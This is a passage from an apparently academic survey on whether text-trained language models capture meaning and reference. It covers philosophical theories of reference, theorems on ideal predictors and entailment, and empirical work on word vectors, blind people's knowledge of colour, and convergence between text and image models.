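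For other words, the theory has to specify which connections matter. If they all do, then learning any new fact about scalpels changes the meaning of "scalpel", and with it the meaning of every connected word. This is the problem of holism. Two models trained on slightly different text would not mean quite the same thing by any word, and neither would two people who disagreed about anything. Counting only the connections that define a word would help. But *Language Models and Meaning* points out that in training, "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" and "A scalpel is sharp" are both just likely sentences, and nothing marks the first as a definition. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether even people can separate definitions from other facts.

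The theory also has to explain what makes a sentence true. "The ice has melted" is true if some particular ice has melted, and the sentence's relations to other sentences don't determine which ice that is. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be equally coherent, so something besides coherence must explain why one of them fits our world. Millière and Buckner note that the philosopher Ned Block's original version of the theory included links to perception and behaviour, but a model trained only on text has neither in any straightforward sense.

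### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a language model's words might refer to things, using a theory that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On this theory, a name refers to someone because a chain of speakers connects its present use to the occasion when that person received the name. A person who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, or who has false beliefs about him, can still refer to him. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but they still refer to it. If speakers don't need contact with a thing or much knowledge of it, a language model might refer to it too, provided that the model counts as part of the community that uses the word.

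The weak point is whether a language model counts as a speaker. Kripke required people to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model has intentions of this kind, and Millière and Buckner describe several ways around the problem. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can take the place of an intention, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

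Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare language models to other cultural technologies for passing on what people have written, so that a model's output has meaning only because human text does. They also point out that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for one part of it, which is a difficulty for their view because no earlier speaker could have supplied the name. They suggest that we may credit a model with intentions if that best explains its behaviour, but this brings back the requirement for intentions that borrowed reference was supposed to avoid.

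The less this theory requires of a speaker, the less we learn about the speaker's internal states from the fact that its words refer. If mechanical repetition is enough, then ELIZA referred to the user's actual boyfriend when it printed "your boyfriend", even though the program had only copied the word. In that case, a language model could also refer to things in the world without encoding anything about them.

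### States with the function of tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus more on internal states than on words. They draw on theories of how brain states come to be about things. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because a representation can be wrong and smoke can't. For a representation to be wrong, there must be a standard for getting it right, and many of these theories base that standard on history. For example, evolution kept certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a cell that responds when there is no edge has made an error. On such theories, a state must carry information that the system uses, and a history of selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

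A language model's states can carry information about the world indirectly, because the world influences what people write. "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, lists three events in the order they happened. It is harder to show that a state has the function of tracking the world, because pretraining also rewards a model for predicting falsehoods that people often write, as in Williams's Warsaw example.

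Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can supply the missing standard of correctness. When people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, training favours internal states that help produce true answers. If the model names the wrong capital for a country, it fails at something its training shaped it to do. On this account, a model trained only on text can have states that are about the world, and giving a model a camera does not guarantee that it has such states.

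One objection is that raters reward answers they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake, training rewards it, so the model's resulting function may be to produce convincing answers rather than true ones. An automatic check such as a unit test is less vulnerable to this, because whether a program passes doesn't depend on what anyone believes. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that prediction needs no grounding, but that a system can get grounding without a body by acting in a digital environment that responds consistently. If so, for a model trained on the results of running its own code, the case that it represents files and programs would be stronger than the case that it represents horses.

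The account attributes much less to base models. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can give a base model a temporary function. After seeing a few colour words paired with the amounts of red, green and blue that a screen uses to display them, GPT-3 could often work out the amounts for new colour words. A wrong answer would be wrong because it didn't match the colour itself. They count this as learning, although the model's weights don't change and the effect ends when the prompt is removed.

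In Laubrock's experiments, some base models held information about truth that affected their answers only after post-training. Because function-based accounts appeal to history, they might have the odd consequence that similar states represent truth only from then on, although the information was already there. Coelho Mollo and Millière are careful not to claim that such grounding is evidence of understanding, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what it achieves if it is not.

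### Reference and structure come apart

The rule books in Searle's room could contain a full record of some coloured blocks, like SHRDLU's, with instructions for updating it. The man would still not understand Chinese, so Searle's argument would not change. Harnad's learner could work out from the dictionary which words are close in meaning and which name kinds of something else, without knowing what any of them stand for. Neither argument gives a reason to expect a language model's internal states to lack structure.

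Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn some structure from text. They cite evidence that language models learn about verb agreement and other parts of grammar, and they allow that a model could learn even abstract descriptions of a sentence's structure from form alone. They also write that BERT, a language model from 2018, had probably learned "something about meaning", though only an incomplete reflection of it. But they deny that a model could learn enough about sticks and bears from text to give useful advice in a new situation. Experiments could provide evidence against this claim, because it is about what a model can encode and use. The word "haphazardly" in the definition of a stochastic parrot, taken literally, can be tested in the same way.

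Evidence that a model encodes structure doesn't establish that its states refer to anything either. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the arrangement of a model's states sometimes matches the arrangement of colours or places, but deny that a match is enough to make the states about those things. A sceptic about reference can therefore accept that a network trained on Othello moves encodes the state of the board, or that text and image models arrange concepts in similar ways.

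The word "understand" can cover either question. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. About half said that it could. Respondents who expected such a model to encode grammar or geography could have answered yes for that reason, or no for Searle's reasons. The survey took place some months before the release of ChatGPT, so opinion may have shifted since.

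## What theorems say about perfect prediction and meaning

The octopus argument relies on intuitions about how much a very intelligent listener could work out from text. Some researchers have tried to replace those intuitions with proofs. They define a source of text, a learner and a task, then prove what the learner must keep track of or can never recover. The proofs assume ideal learners and simplified speakers, so their relevance depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

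### Tracking something that no one wrote down

The even process is a source that produces only 0s and 1s, with the 1s between 0s always in runs of even length, as in 0110011110. It has two hidden states, Even and Odd, which never appear in the output. In Even, the source either writes 0 and stays in Even or writes 1 and moves to Odd, with equal probability. In Odd, it always writes 1 and returns to Even.

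Two thirds of the symbols are 1s. A predictor that uses only this frequency gives the next 1 a probability of 2/3 every time, and its average loss is 0.918 bits per symbol (a bit is the unit for base-2 logarithms and equals 0.69 nats). A better predictor tracks whether the current run of 1s is even or odd. The source is in the Even state 2/3 of the time and in the Odd state 1/3 of the time, according to *Agentic Information Theory* (2025). This predictor's average loss is one bit in Even, where the two symbols are equally likely, and zero in Odd, where the next symbol is certain. Its overall average is 2/3 of a bit, the lowest any predictor can achieve. The frequency-only predictor loses about a quarter of a bit more because it treats the pattern in the runs as chance. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes this as a general effect, in which regularities that an observer misses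 appear as randomness.

A predictor that sees only a fixed number of recent symbols cannot reach the optimum. If it sees the last ten symbols and one of them is a 0, it can count the 1s since then. But if all ten are 1s, the run could have started any number of symbols earlier, and the predictor is no better off than if it had seen nothing. This can happen with a window of any length, so *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) classifies the process as one that cannot be predicted exactly from any finite history. A long window comes close, however. A ten-symbol window is all 1s only about 3% of the time, and its average loss is 0.675 bits, compared with an optimum of 0.667.

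Computational mechanics, the theory of what prediction requires, generalises from examples like this one. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) groups histories that give the same probabilities to everything that could follow, and calls each group a causal state. Knowing the causal state is as useful for prediction as knowing the entire past, and no simpler grouping predicts as well. A perfect predictor therefore has to distinguish any two histories that give different probabilities to what follows. The even process has two causal states, one for histories that end in an even run of 1s and one for those that end in an odd run.

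This holds even if both histories give the same prediction for the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. If an observer starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01", the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the observer can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. The two histories differ on the following digit, which is certain to be 0 after "01" but is 1 three times out of four after "10". A predictor that merged the two histories would predict the next digit just as well, but the one after it less accurately.

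### Belief states inside trained networks

An observer who can't tell which hidden state a source is in can still give each state a probability. Theorists call this list of probabilities a belief state, although the term implies nothing about psychology. When a new symbol arrives, the observer updates the list by Bayes' rule:

new probability of state j ∝ sum over all states i of (old probability of i) × (probability that i writes the symbol and moves to j)

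Someone who starts reading the even process at a random point should give Even a probability of 2/3. After one 1, the two states are equally likely, and after a second 1, the probability of Even is 2/3 again. After the first 0, the source is certainly in Even, because it can write a 0 only from Even and is still there right after writing it.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps only its current internal state, so to predict perfectly, that state must hold all the information from earlier tokens that is relevant to later ones. A transformer, the usual design for language models, can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it might compute a distinction only when a prediction depends on it. Shai and colleagues thought it much less obvious that the same requirement applies to transformers, and tested this by experiment.

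They trained a small transformer on the output of a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at ever smaller scales. The researchers computed this fractal from the source, then used a linear probe to look for it in the 64 numbers the network computes for each token at its last layer. The probe recovered a close copy of the fractal.

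With 64 numbers to combine, a probe might produce an interesting shape by accident, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually over training. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs still worked on the remaining 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the probe placed everything near the centre of the triangle.

A second source gives stronger evidence that the network tracked more than the next symbol. This source generates two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the two differ. An ideal observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched the distances between next-digit predictions (R²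 = 0.31). The probe failed on every individual layer and worked only when it used all the layers together. The last layer only has to predict the next digit, so it can drop distinctions that matter only for later digits.

Shai and colleagues also describe two follow-ups from a 2024 research competition. Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it predicted the second source perfectly, although a linear probe could not recover the belief states from it. So perfect prediction does not require a network to store belief states in a form that a linear probe can read, and we know that trained networks do so only from experiments. Those experiments relied on probes and did not test whether the networks use the belief states to update their predictions.

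Ordinary text is a much harder case than the sources in the experiments, which had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. One can describe any body of text as the output of a source with hidden states if the source can have infinitely many, but then a network has too few numbers per token to represent beliefs about the hidden state without compression. The theory also defines hidden states only by what text can follow. "She left the ice in the sun" and "She left the ice in the freezer" have different likely continuations, so a perfect predictor must keep them apart. It might do this by tracking the condition of the ice, but the theorem doesn't require a separate part of its internal state to represent the ice or its temperature.

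### Meaning from assertions

Both sides of the debate over Bender and Koller's Java example agreed that unit tests give a model some evidence of what code does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether such evidence could ever be enough to learn what code means. A unit test typically asserts that two expressions, such as x and 3, have the same value. They imagined a learner that can find out whether any two expressions have the same value at a given place in a program. This learner gets more evidence than real code provides, since real code contains only the assertions that someone happened to write.

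The learner can be any computer program, and it must produce a representation of each expression after asking a finite number of questions. A second program, which can't ask questions, must then use these representations to decide correctly whether two expressions are equal in any context where both make sense. If this is possible, the learner can emulate the meanings of the language. Emulation in this sense requires no contact with whatever the expressions stand for.

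Emulation is always possible if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property the researchers call strong transparency. Arithmetic without variables has this property, since "2+6" is 8 everywhere. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first match. "2+6", "4+4" and "8" all get the same position, so the second program only has to compare two numbers. As with Harnad's dictionary, though, nothing in this procedure connects "8" with eight apples.

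Merrill and colleagues also constructed a family of languages for which emulation is impossible. Each language has its own secret number m, which may be infinite. Its programs contain a function that checks whether n is less than m, and the learner has to represent when this function equals "True". Suppose the learner queries n = 5, 80 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. Then m could be 1,001 or it could be infinite. The learner produces the same representations in both cases, although the correct answers differ for n = 1,001. Further queries leave the same problem at larger numbers.

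The proof is sound, but it supports scepticism about language models less than it may seem to. It requires the learner to be right for every n, however large. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs about m with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The obstacle also has little to do with text. Someone who could run the programs and read their output would learn whether n is less than m for each n they tried. The assertions give the same information, so this person could never rule out a larger m either.

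Merrill and colleagues did not claim to have proved anything about English. They expected English to be harder than code, since the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on surroundings the text never mentions. They also noted that their definition allows no errors, whereas we usually say people understand a language even if they sometimes make mistakes.

### Entailment from the habits of cooperative speakers

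Assertions of equality are rare in ordinary writing, but what people choose to write may also carry evidence of meaning. "I have two cats. I have a cat" is odd because the second sentence adds nothing. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this observation into a test for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is.

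They began with speakers who pick sentences at random from everything they believe to be true. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(x followed by y) = p(x followed by x)

Let x be "John has at least two cats" and y be "John has at least one cat". Anyone who believes x also believes y, so after saying x they are as likely to say y as to repeat x. But some people who say y believe that John has exactly one cat, and they never go on to say x. So y followed by x is rarer than y said twice, and the test correctly finds that y does not entail x.

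People don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem is about more realistic speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice. A Gricean speaker prefers texts that tell the listener more and cost less effort, with probability

p(text | beliefs) ∝ exp(α × information − cost)

where α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. The listener is assumed to absorb every sentence fully, so a sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said conveys no information. For these speakers, the test for whether x entails y is

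p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops there. The left side compares saying y after x with saying nothing more. If x entails y, then y is uninformative at that point, and only its cost affects the ratio. The right side measures this cost by using a case where y is certain to be uninformative, namely straight after y itself.

Suppose that after saying "I have a cat", people are 1% as likely to repeat the sentence as to stop. If they are also 1% as likely to add "I have a cat" as to stop after saying "I have two cats", the ratios match, and the test indicates that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". After "I have a dog", "I have a cat" adds information, so the ratio might be 20%. Dividing this ratio by the ratio for repetition and taking the natural logarithm gives a score, which is zero for entailment and about 3 for the dog example. A later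 erratum added the exception that a rare pair of sentences that almost contradict each other can also score zero.

A perfect model of text by Gricean speakers would thus contain enough information to determine which sentences entail which, apart from such cases. This is a serious objection to the claim that text has no information about meaning. But the theorem is about a model's output probabilities, so an enormous table listing the probability of every text would satisfy it too, though nothing in the table would represent entailment until someone applied the test.

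The test is also hard to use in practice. Estimating the probabilities of four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as much data. A language model can estimate the probability of text it has never seen, but the test relies on the probability of saying the same sentence twice. People seldom do that, so training does little to make a model's estimate of this probability accurate. In a toy language with seven utterances and three possible situations, Merrill and colleagues found that even a simple model that used only the two previous words gave entailed pairs scores closer to zero than other pairs.

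Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled for entailment. The scores separated entailed pairs from the others better than chance, but entailed pairs tended to have higher scores, whereas the theory predicted lower ones. The reversed test worked better for models that were better at predicting text. Pairs whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" were an exception, and mostly matched the original prediction.

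To find out why, the researchers searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences already entailed by the previous five. By their reasoning, at most about one in 22,000 of a Gricean speaker's sentences should be redundant in this way. The actual rate ranged from about one in 400 on Wikipedia to about one in 50 in a collection of news articles. Many of the redundant sentences repeated a point for emphasis. Others summed up or drew a conclusion, as when a reviewer complains at length about some oysters and then says they were disappointing.

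The researchers tried two ways of making the speakers more realistic. The first assumed that people repeat themselves in case a listener misses something. If so, a version of the test with extra repetitions should have worked in its original direction, but it didn't. The second assumed that people give reasons to make a conclusion easier to take in. This would make the conclusion more likely after the reasons, which could explain the reversal, but it doesn't yet predict why some kinds of sentence are exceptions.

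The reversal is evidence against the model of speakers but does not affect the theorem. The experiment is only moderate evidence that the language models' probabilities reflect entailment, because sentences that follow from one another often share words and a topic, which could also make an entailed sentence more probable. Merrill and colleagues' comparison based on sentence length would not remove this effect. They acknowledged that errors in the language models' probabilities might explain the reversal.

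### A cap on recovering what a speaker meant

Entailment belongs to conventional meaning, whereas Bender and Koller were more concerned with what a speaker intends to communicate. In August 2026, Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, proved a limit on how well anyone can recover this from an utterance. They write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, which includes everything except the current utterance. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning once the utterance is known splits into two parts:

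H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The term H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who has the full context, and is usually small. The term I(M; C | U) is the information about the meaning that only the context supplies. For example, Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so someone may ask the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" after a dinner with one other person. The listener can tell only from the situation who might have the gum.

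A language model computes its internal states from its input, so if the input is only U, the states can't contain more information about M than U does. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on the error rate e when there are k possible meanings:

H(M | U) ≤ H₂(e) + e × log₂(k − 1)

Here H₂(e) is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right. With four possible meanings and one bit of remaining uncertainty, e must be at least 0.19, so a decoder can be right at most about 81% of the time. It can reach this limit if one meaning has a probability of 81% and the other three share the rest equally. But the uncertainty is also one bit when two meanings are equally likely and the other two are impossible, and then the best guess is right only half the time. The 81% limit may therefore be well above what a decoder can achieve.

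Cheng and Cotterell compared the cap with the performance of real decoders. They first built artificial languages with ten meanings, in which some utterances were clear by themselves and others only in context. Small networks trained to recover the meaning from the utterance stayed below the cap, as the proof implies they must. They then took about 900,000 Mandarin television subtitles, a fifth of which had a dropped pronoun, and used the internal states of six models to predict which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. The cap was about 93%. Simply reading the pronoun when it was there and guessing "I" when it wasn't scored 85%, and the models did not do much better.

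This cap seems to leave out some of the evidence in a subtitle. Cheng and Cotterell counted 13 forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a dropped pronoun, but the other words in a sentence can also suggest who is meant. A decoder that used those words well might exceed 93% without contradicting the theorem, because the uncertainty would be lower given the whole sentence than given the form alone.

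In another experiment, one person described one of three colour patches so that a partner who could see all three could pick it out. The researchers kept only the rounds in which the partner chose correctly. The six models had only the description and had to estimate the colour to within a set distance. The estimated cap on their success rate was 70%, and all six stayed below it.

Three of the six models had also been trained on images, but the same limit applied to them because they too received only the words. It would also apply to a person who read a single subtitle without knowing what the programme was about. Despite the paper's title, the theorem limits what anyone can recover from an isolated utterance, however they learned the language. It doesn't show that someone who learns from text must grasp meaning less well than someone who also learns through sight and touch.

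Language models rarely receive an isolated utterance. Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context includes the earlier conversation, which a model normally has in its input. Let T be the preceding text and R the rest of the context. The same equation then becomes

H(M | U, T) = H(M | U, T, R) + I(M; R | U, T)

The preceding text can reduce the average uncertainty about the meaning but cannot increase it. For example, an earlier line such as "Thanks for dinner, you two" narrows down who might have the gum. The relevant cap for a language model depends on I(M; R | U, T), the information that is in the situation but not in the text so far. This is probably large for television dialogue, where viewers can see who is looking at whom, and small for an encyclopedia article, whose author wrote for strangers who would have only the text. Cheng and Cotterell did not measure this quantity and left the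 effect of adding context to future work.

### Trained models and incomplete text

A trained model is not a perfect predictor, and it can predict almost perfectly while missing much of the structure in its source. In the even process, a predictor that sees only the last ten symbols never tracks longer runs, yet its loss is within 0.01 bits of the optimum. Training might not remove such a small difference, especially if using the network's limited capacity elsewhere reduces the loss more. The theorems about perfect predictors don't specify how close to perfect a model must be before it has to track a given hidden fact. Shai and colleagues found that their networks' belief states became more accurate as the loss fell, but their sources had only a few hidden states.

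Merrill and colleagues proved in 2022 that an ideal model's probabilities determine any relation between meanings, not only entailment, as long as every difference in meaning changes the probability of some text. The proof gives no method for working out the relation from the probabilities, and there may be no method that a computer could carry out. The theorem's condition is plausible for differences in meaning that affect how people use words, but many facts about the world, such as the number of hairs on Caesar's head, affect nothing that anyone writes.

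*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is a basic obstacle to learning about the world from language. Different situations can lead people to write the same words, so the words don't determine the situation, and more text may not help. This is an argument, not a theorem, and its strength depends on the fact in question. People have written about the positions of cities, the colours of fruit and the order of historical events millions of times, in sentences that constrain one another. No theorem establishes how much of this information text preserves.

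## How much of the world can be recovered from word counts

Researchers can test how much information about the world survives in text by looking for it directly, without a large language model. The simplest method ignores grammar and counts how often words occur near one another. Any information recovered this way is also available to a language model, so finding it inside one does not show that the model has learned more than such counts.

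In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. Firth summarized it as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". For example, van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, suggest that we might learn that "odd", "strange" and "weird" are related because people use them in similar contexts. But words used in similar contexts can also be opposites. "Hot" and "cold" share many contexts, since people say much the same things about hot water and cold water.

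### From counts to coordinates

Suppose someone goes through a text and counts how often three words occur within five words of four others. The numbers here are invented:

| | cup | hot | winter | fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 60 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| cocoa | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| snow | 1 | 4 | 40 | 35 | 80 |
| Total | 72 | 40 | 48 | 40 | 200 |

"Coffee" has much larger counts than "cocoa" simply because it is a more common word. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word w and a context word c occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

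PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

"Coffee" with "cup" makes up 60 of the 200 pairs, a probability of 0.30. "Coffee" is in half of all pairs and "cup" in 36% of them, so if the words were unrelated, the probability would be 0.18. The PMI is the natural logarithm of 0.30/0.18, or 0.51. For "cocoa" and "cup" it is the logarithm of 0.055/0.036, or 0.42, and for "snow" and "cup" it is −3.36. The full table is:

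| | cup | hot | winter | fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.51 | 0.41 | −1.39 | −1.61 |
| cocoa | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.88 | −1.39 |
| snow | −3.36 | −1.39 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Each row now gives a word's coordinates. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two rows, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is 0.99 for "coffee" and "cocoa" and −0.54 for "coffee" and "snow". The rows for the two drinks are similar even though the table doesn't record how often their names occur near each other.

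### Synonyms and analogies

Real tables have tens of thousands of rows, and most of their cells are empty. In 1997, the psychologists Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais described a way to compress them called latent semantic analysis. They counted how often each of about 60,000 words occurred in each of about 30,000 encyclopedia articles, then replaced each word's row with 300 numbers that preserved as much of the table as possible. Compression gives words with overlapping patterns similar numbers, so two words can end up close together even if they never occur in the same article.

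They tested the result on 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. For each question, the method chose whichever of the four options was closest to the given word. It got 64% right, about the same as the average applicant to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries, and did much worse without the compression. However, the test covered only one skill, and the method ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

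Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, learns word coordinates by going through a text and adjusting each word's vector to better predict the words nearby. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that such models still end up close to a compressed table of PMI values. Word2vec became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and looks for the nearest word, which is "queen". This should work if "king" differs from "queen" in the same way that "man" differs from "woman".

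The scoring made these results look better than they were, because it excluded the three words in the question as possible answers. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that without this rule, the nearest word was usually one of those three, such as "king". "Queen" is already close to "king", so it can be the nearest remaining word even if subtracting "man" and adding "woman" contributes little. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the vectors contain a consistent direction for gender.

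### Maps and calendars

In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan tested whether word statistics also contain geographic information. They applied latent semantic analysis to newspaper text to score the similarity of every pair of the 50 largest cities in the United States, then used a standard algorithm to place the cities on a flat map with similar ones close together. The positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes. Counting how often the names occurred together gave a similar result. The map was rough, but its accuracy was comparable to that of people's own estimates of the positions.

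Karkada and colleagues have since worked out mathematically why such maps appear. They assume that how often two words occur together, relative to how common each one is, depends only on the distance between the things they name. For months, this means that January and February have the same PMI as November and December. Each row of the month table is then the row above it shifted by one place. The patterns that best summarise a table like this are waves that repeat a whole number of times a year. The slowest wave explains the most, because PMI falls off smoothly as the gap between months grows. It gives month number m the coordinates

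(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

multiplied by a constant. These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, with January opposite July. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning predicts an open curve for them.

Both shapes appeared in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal states of large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, which are not evenly spaced, the match was less close, but the main patterns still varied gradually across the map.

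The circle of months also still appeared when the researchers deleted every count of two months occurring together. Many other words are seasonal, and their counts place the months relative to one another. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, while words for numbers, which have no season, did not work. Information about the calendar is therefore spread across the vocabulary, and a learner could recover it from text that never mentions two months together.

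*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other shapes, including the sphere of the night sky. Counts of how often the names of celestial objects occur together were enough to estimate the objects' positions in the sky. The median cosine between the estimated and true directions was 0.68, an error of about 47 degrees, compared with 90 for random guesses. The estimates are rough, but about as accurate as the theory predicts for that number of objects.

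### What people blind from birth know about appearance

People blind from birth offer a human comparison, because they have to learn about colour from what others say and write. The philosopher John Locke thought they could learn little this way. He argued that a blind person might hear that marigolds are yellow and take "yellow" to be a texture.

Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed a study in which 12 blind and 20 sighted people had rated nine colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The two groups gave very similar ratings, such as red as hot and blue as cold, although the blind participants varied more among themselves. Word vectors trained on fiction predicted the ratings of both groups, with a standardised effect of 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people.

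To find out where these associations came from, van Paridon and Lupyan deleted different kinds of sentence and retrained the vectors. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour word and one of the adjectives, such as "His lips were blue with cold", made no measurable difference. They then asked sighted people for a word that linked each pair, such as "ice" for "blue" and "cold", and deleted the sentences containing those words. This weakened the predictions substantially. It also removed 31% of the text, but a different deletion that removed 80% did less damage, so the loss of text alone probably doesn't explain the result. The association between "blue" and "cold" came mostly from sentences that contained only one of the two words.

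Blind people's knowledge of animals is more uneven. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white, and pigs and flamingos as pink, but blind people made no such groups.

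Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. Someone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is pink. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people agreed far more on words for the animals' colours than on words for their shapes. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's language is little help anyway for learning the typical colours of animals. This is plausible, because people have little reason to mention a colour that everyone can see or already knows.

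In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that Kim and colleagues had dismissed word statistics too quickly. Their word vectors partly predicted blind and sighted people's judgements, captured shape much better than colour, and reflected which animals belong to the same kind. In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed that language was probably a key source of this knowledge, but pointed out that blind and sighted people had more in common with each other than either had with the vectors. The vectors also produced errors that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. The two accounts are compatible, since people could learn from language which kind an animal belongs to and then reason from that. But the goldfish error suggests that simple word vectors are bad at this reasoning.

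A larger language model may do better. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. All three gave higher numbers for objects whose purpose benefits from colour, such as a book of fairy tales, than for matched objects such as an instruction manual. On average, individual blind people's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted people. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 on average with those of both blind and sighted people. Blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker would have wanted, but we can't tell from GPT-4's answers whether it used similar reasoning.

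People can also know a fact about colour without relying on it. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them.

The comparison with blind people supports only a limited conclusion about what a model can learn from text. Blind people must have learned from language that blue is associated with cold, because touch and hearing can't reveal it. But they know from their own bodies what cold is, and they can ask questions. A model trained only on text has to learn about both "blue" and "cold" from text.

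### Comparing text models with image models

If text and photographs both preserve relations among things, a model trained only on text and one trained only on images might arrange the same things in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that as models improve, their internal states become more alike whatever kind of data they learn from, because the data all come from the same world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of a deeper reality.

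They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the images to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they found the ten most similar images according to the first model and the ten most similar captions according to the second. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all items:

score = average of (number of shared neighbours) / 10

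A score of 1 means the lists always match, and chance gives about 0.01. In a replication, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for a small language model and DINOv2, an image model trained without text, which means they shared on average between one and two neighbours out of ten. In the 2024 study, language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher.

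Koepke and colleagues argue that the test detects only coarse similarity. With 1,024 varied images, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. With more cars in the collection, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. But when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the score stayed stable across collection sizes. The models are therefore similar in how they group items into broad categories, but much less so in which items they place closest together within a category.

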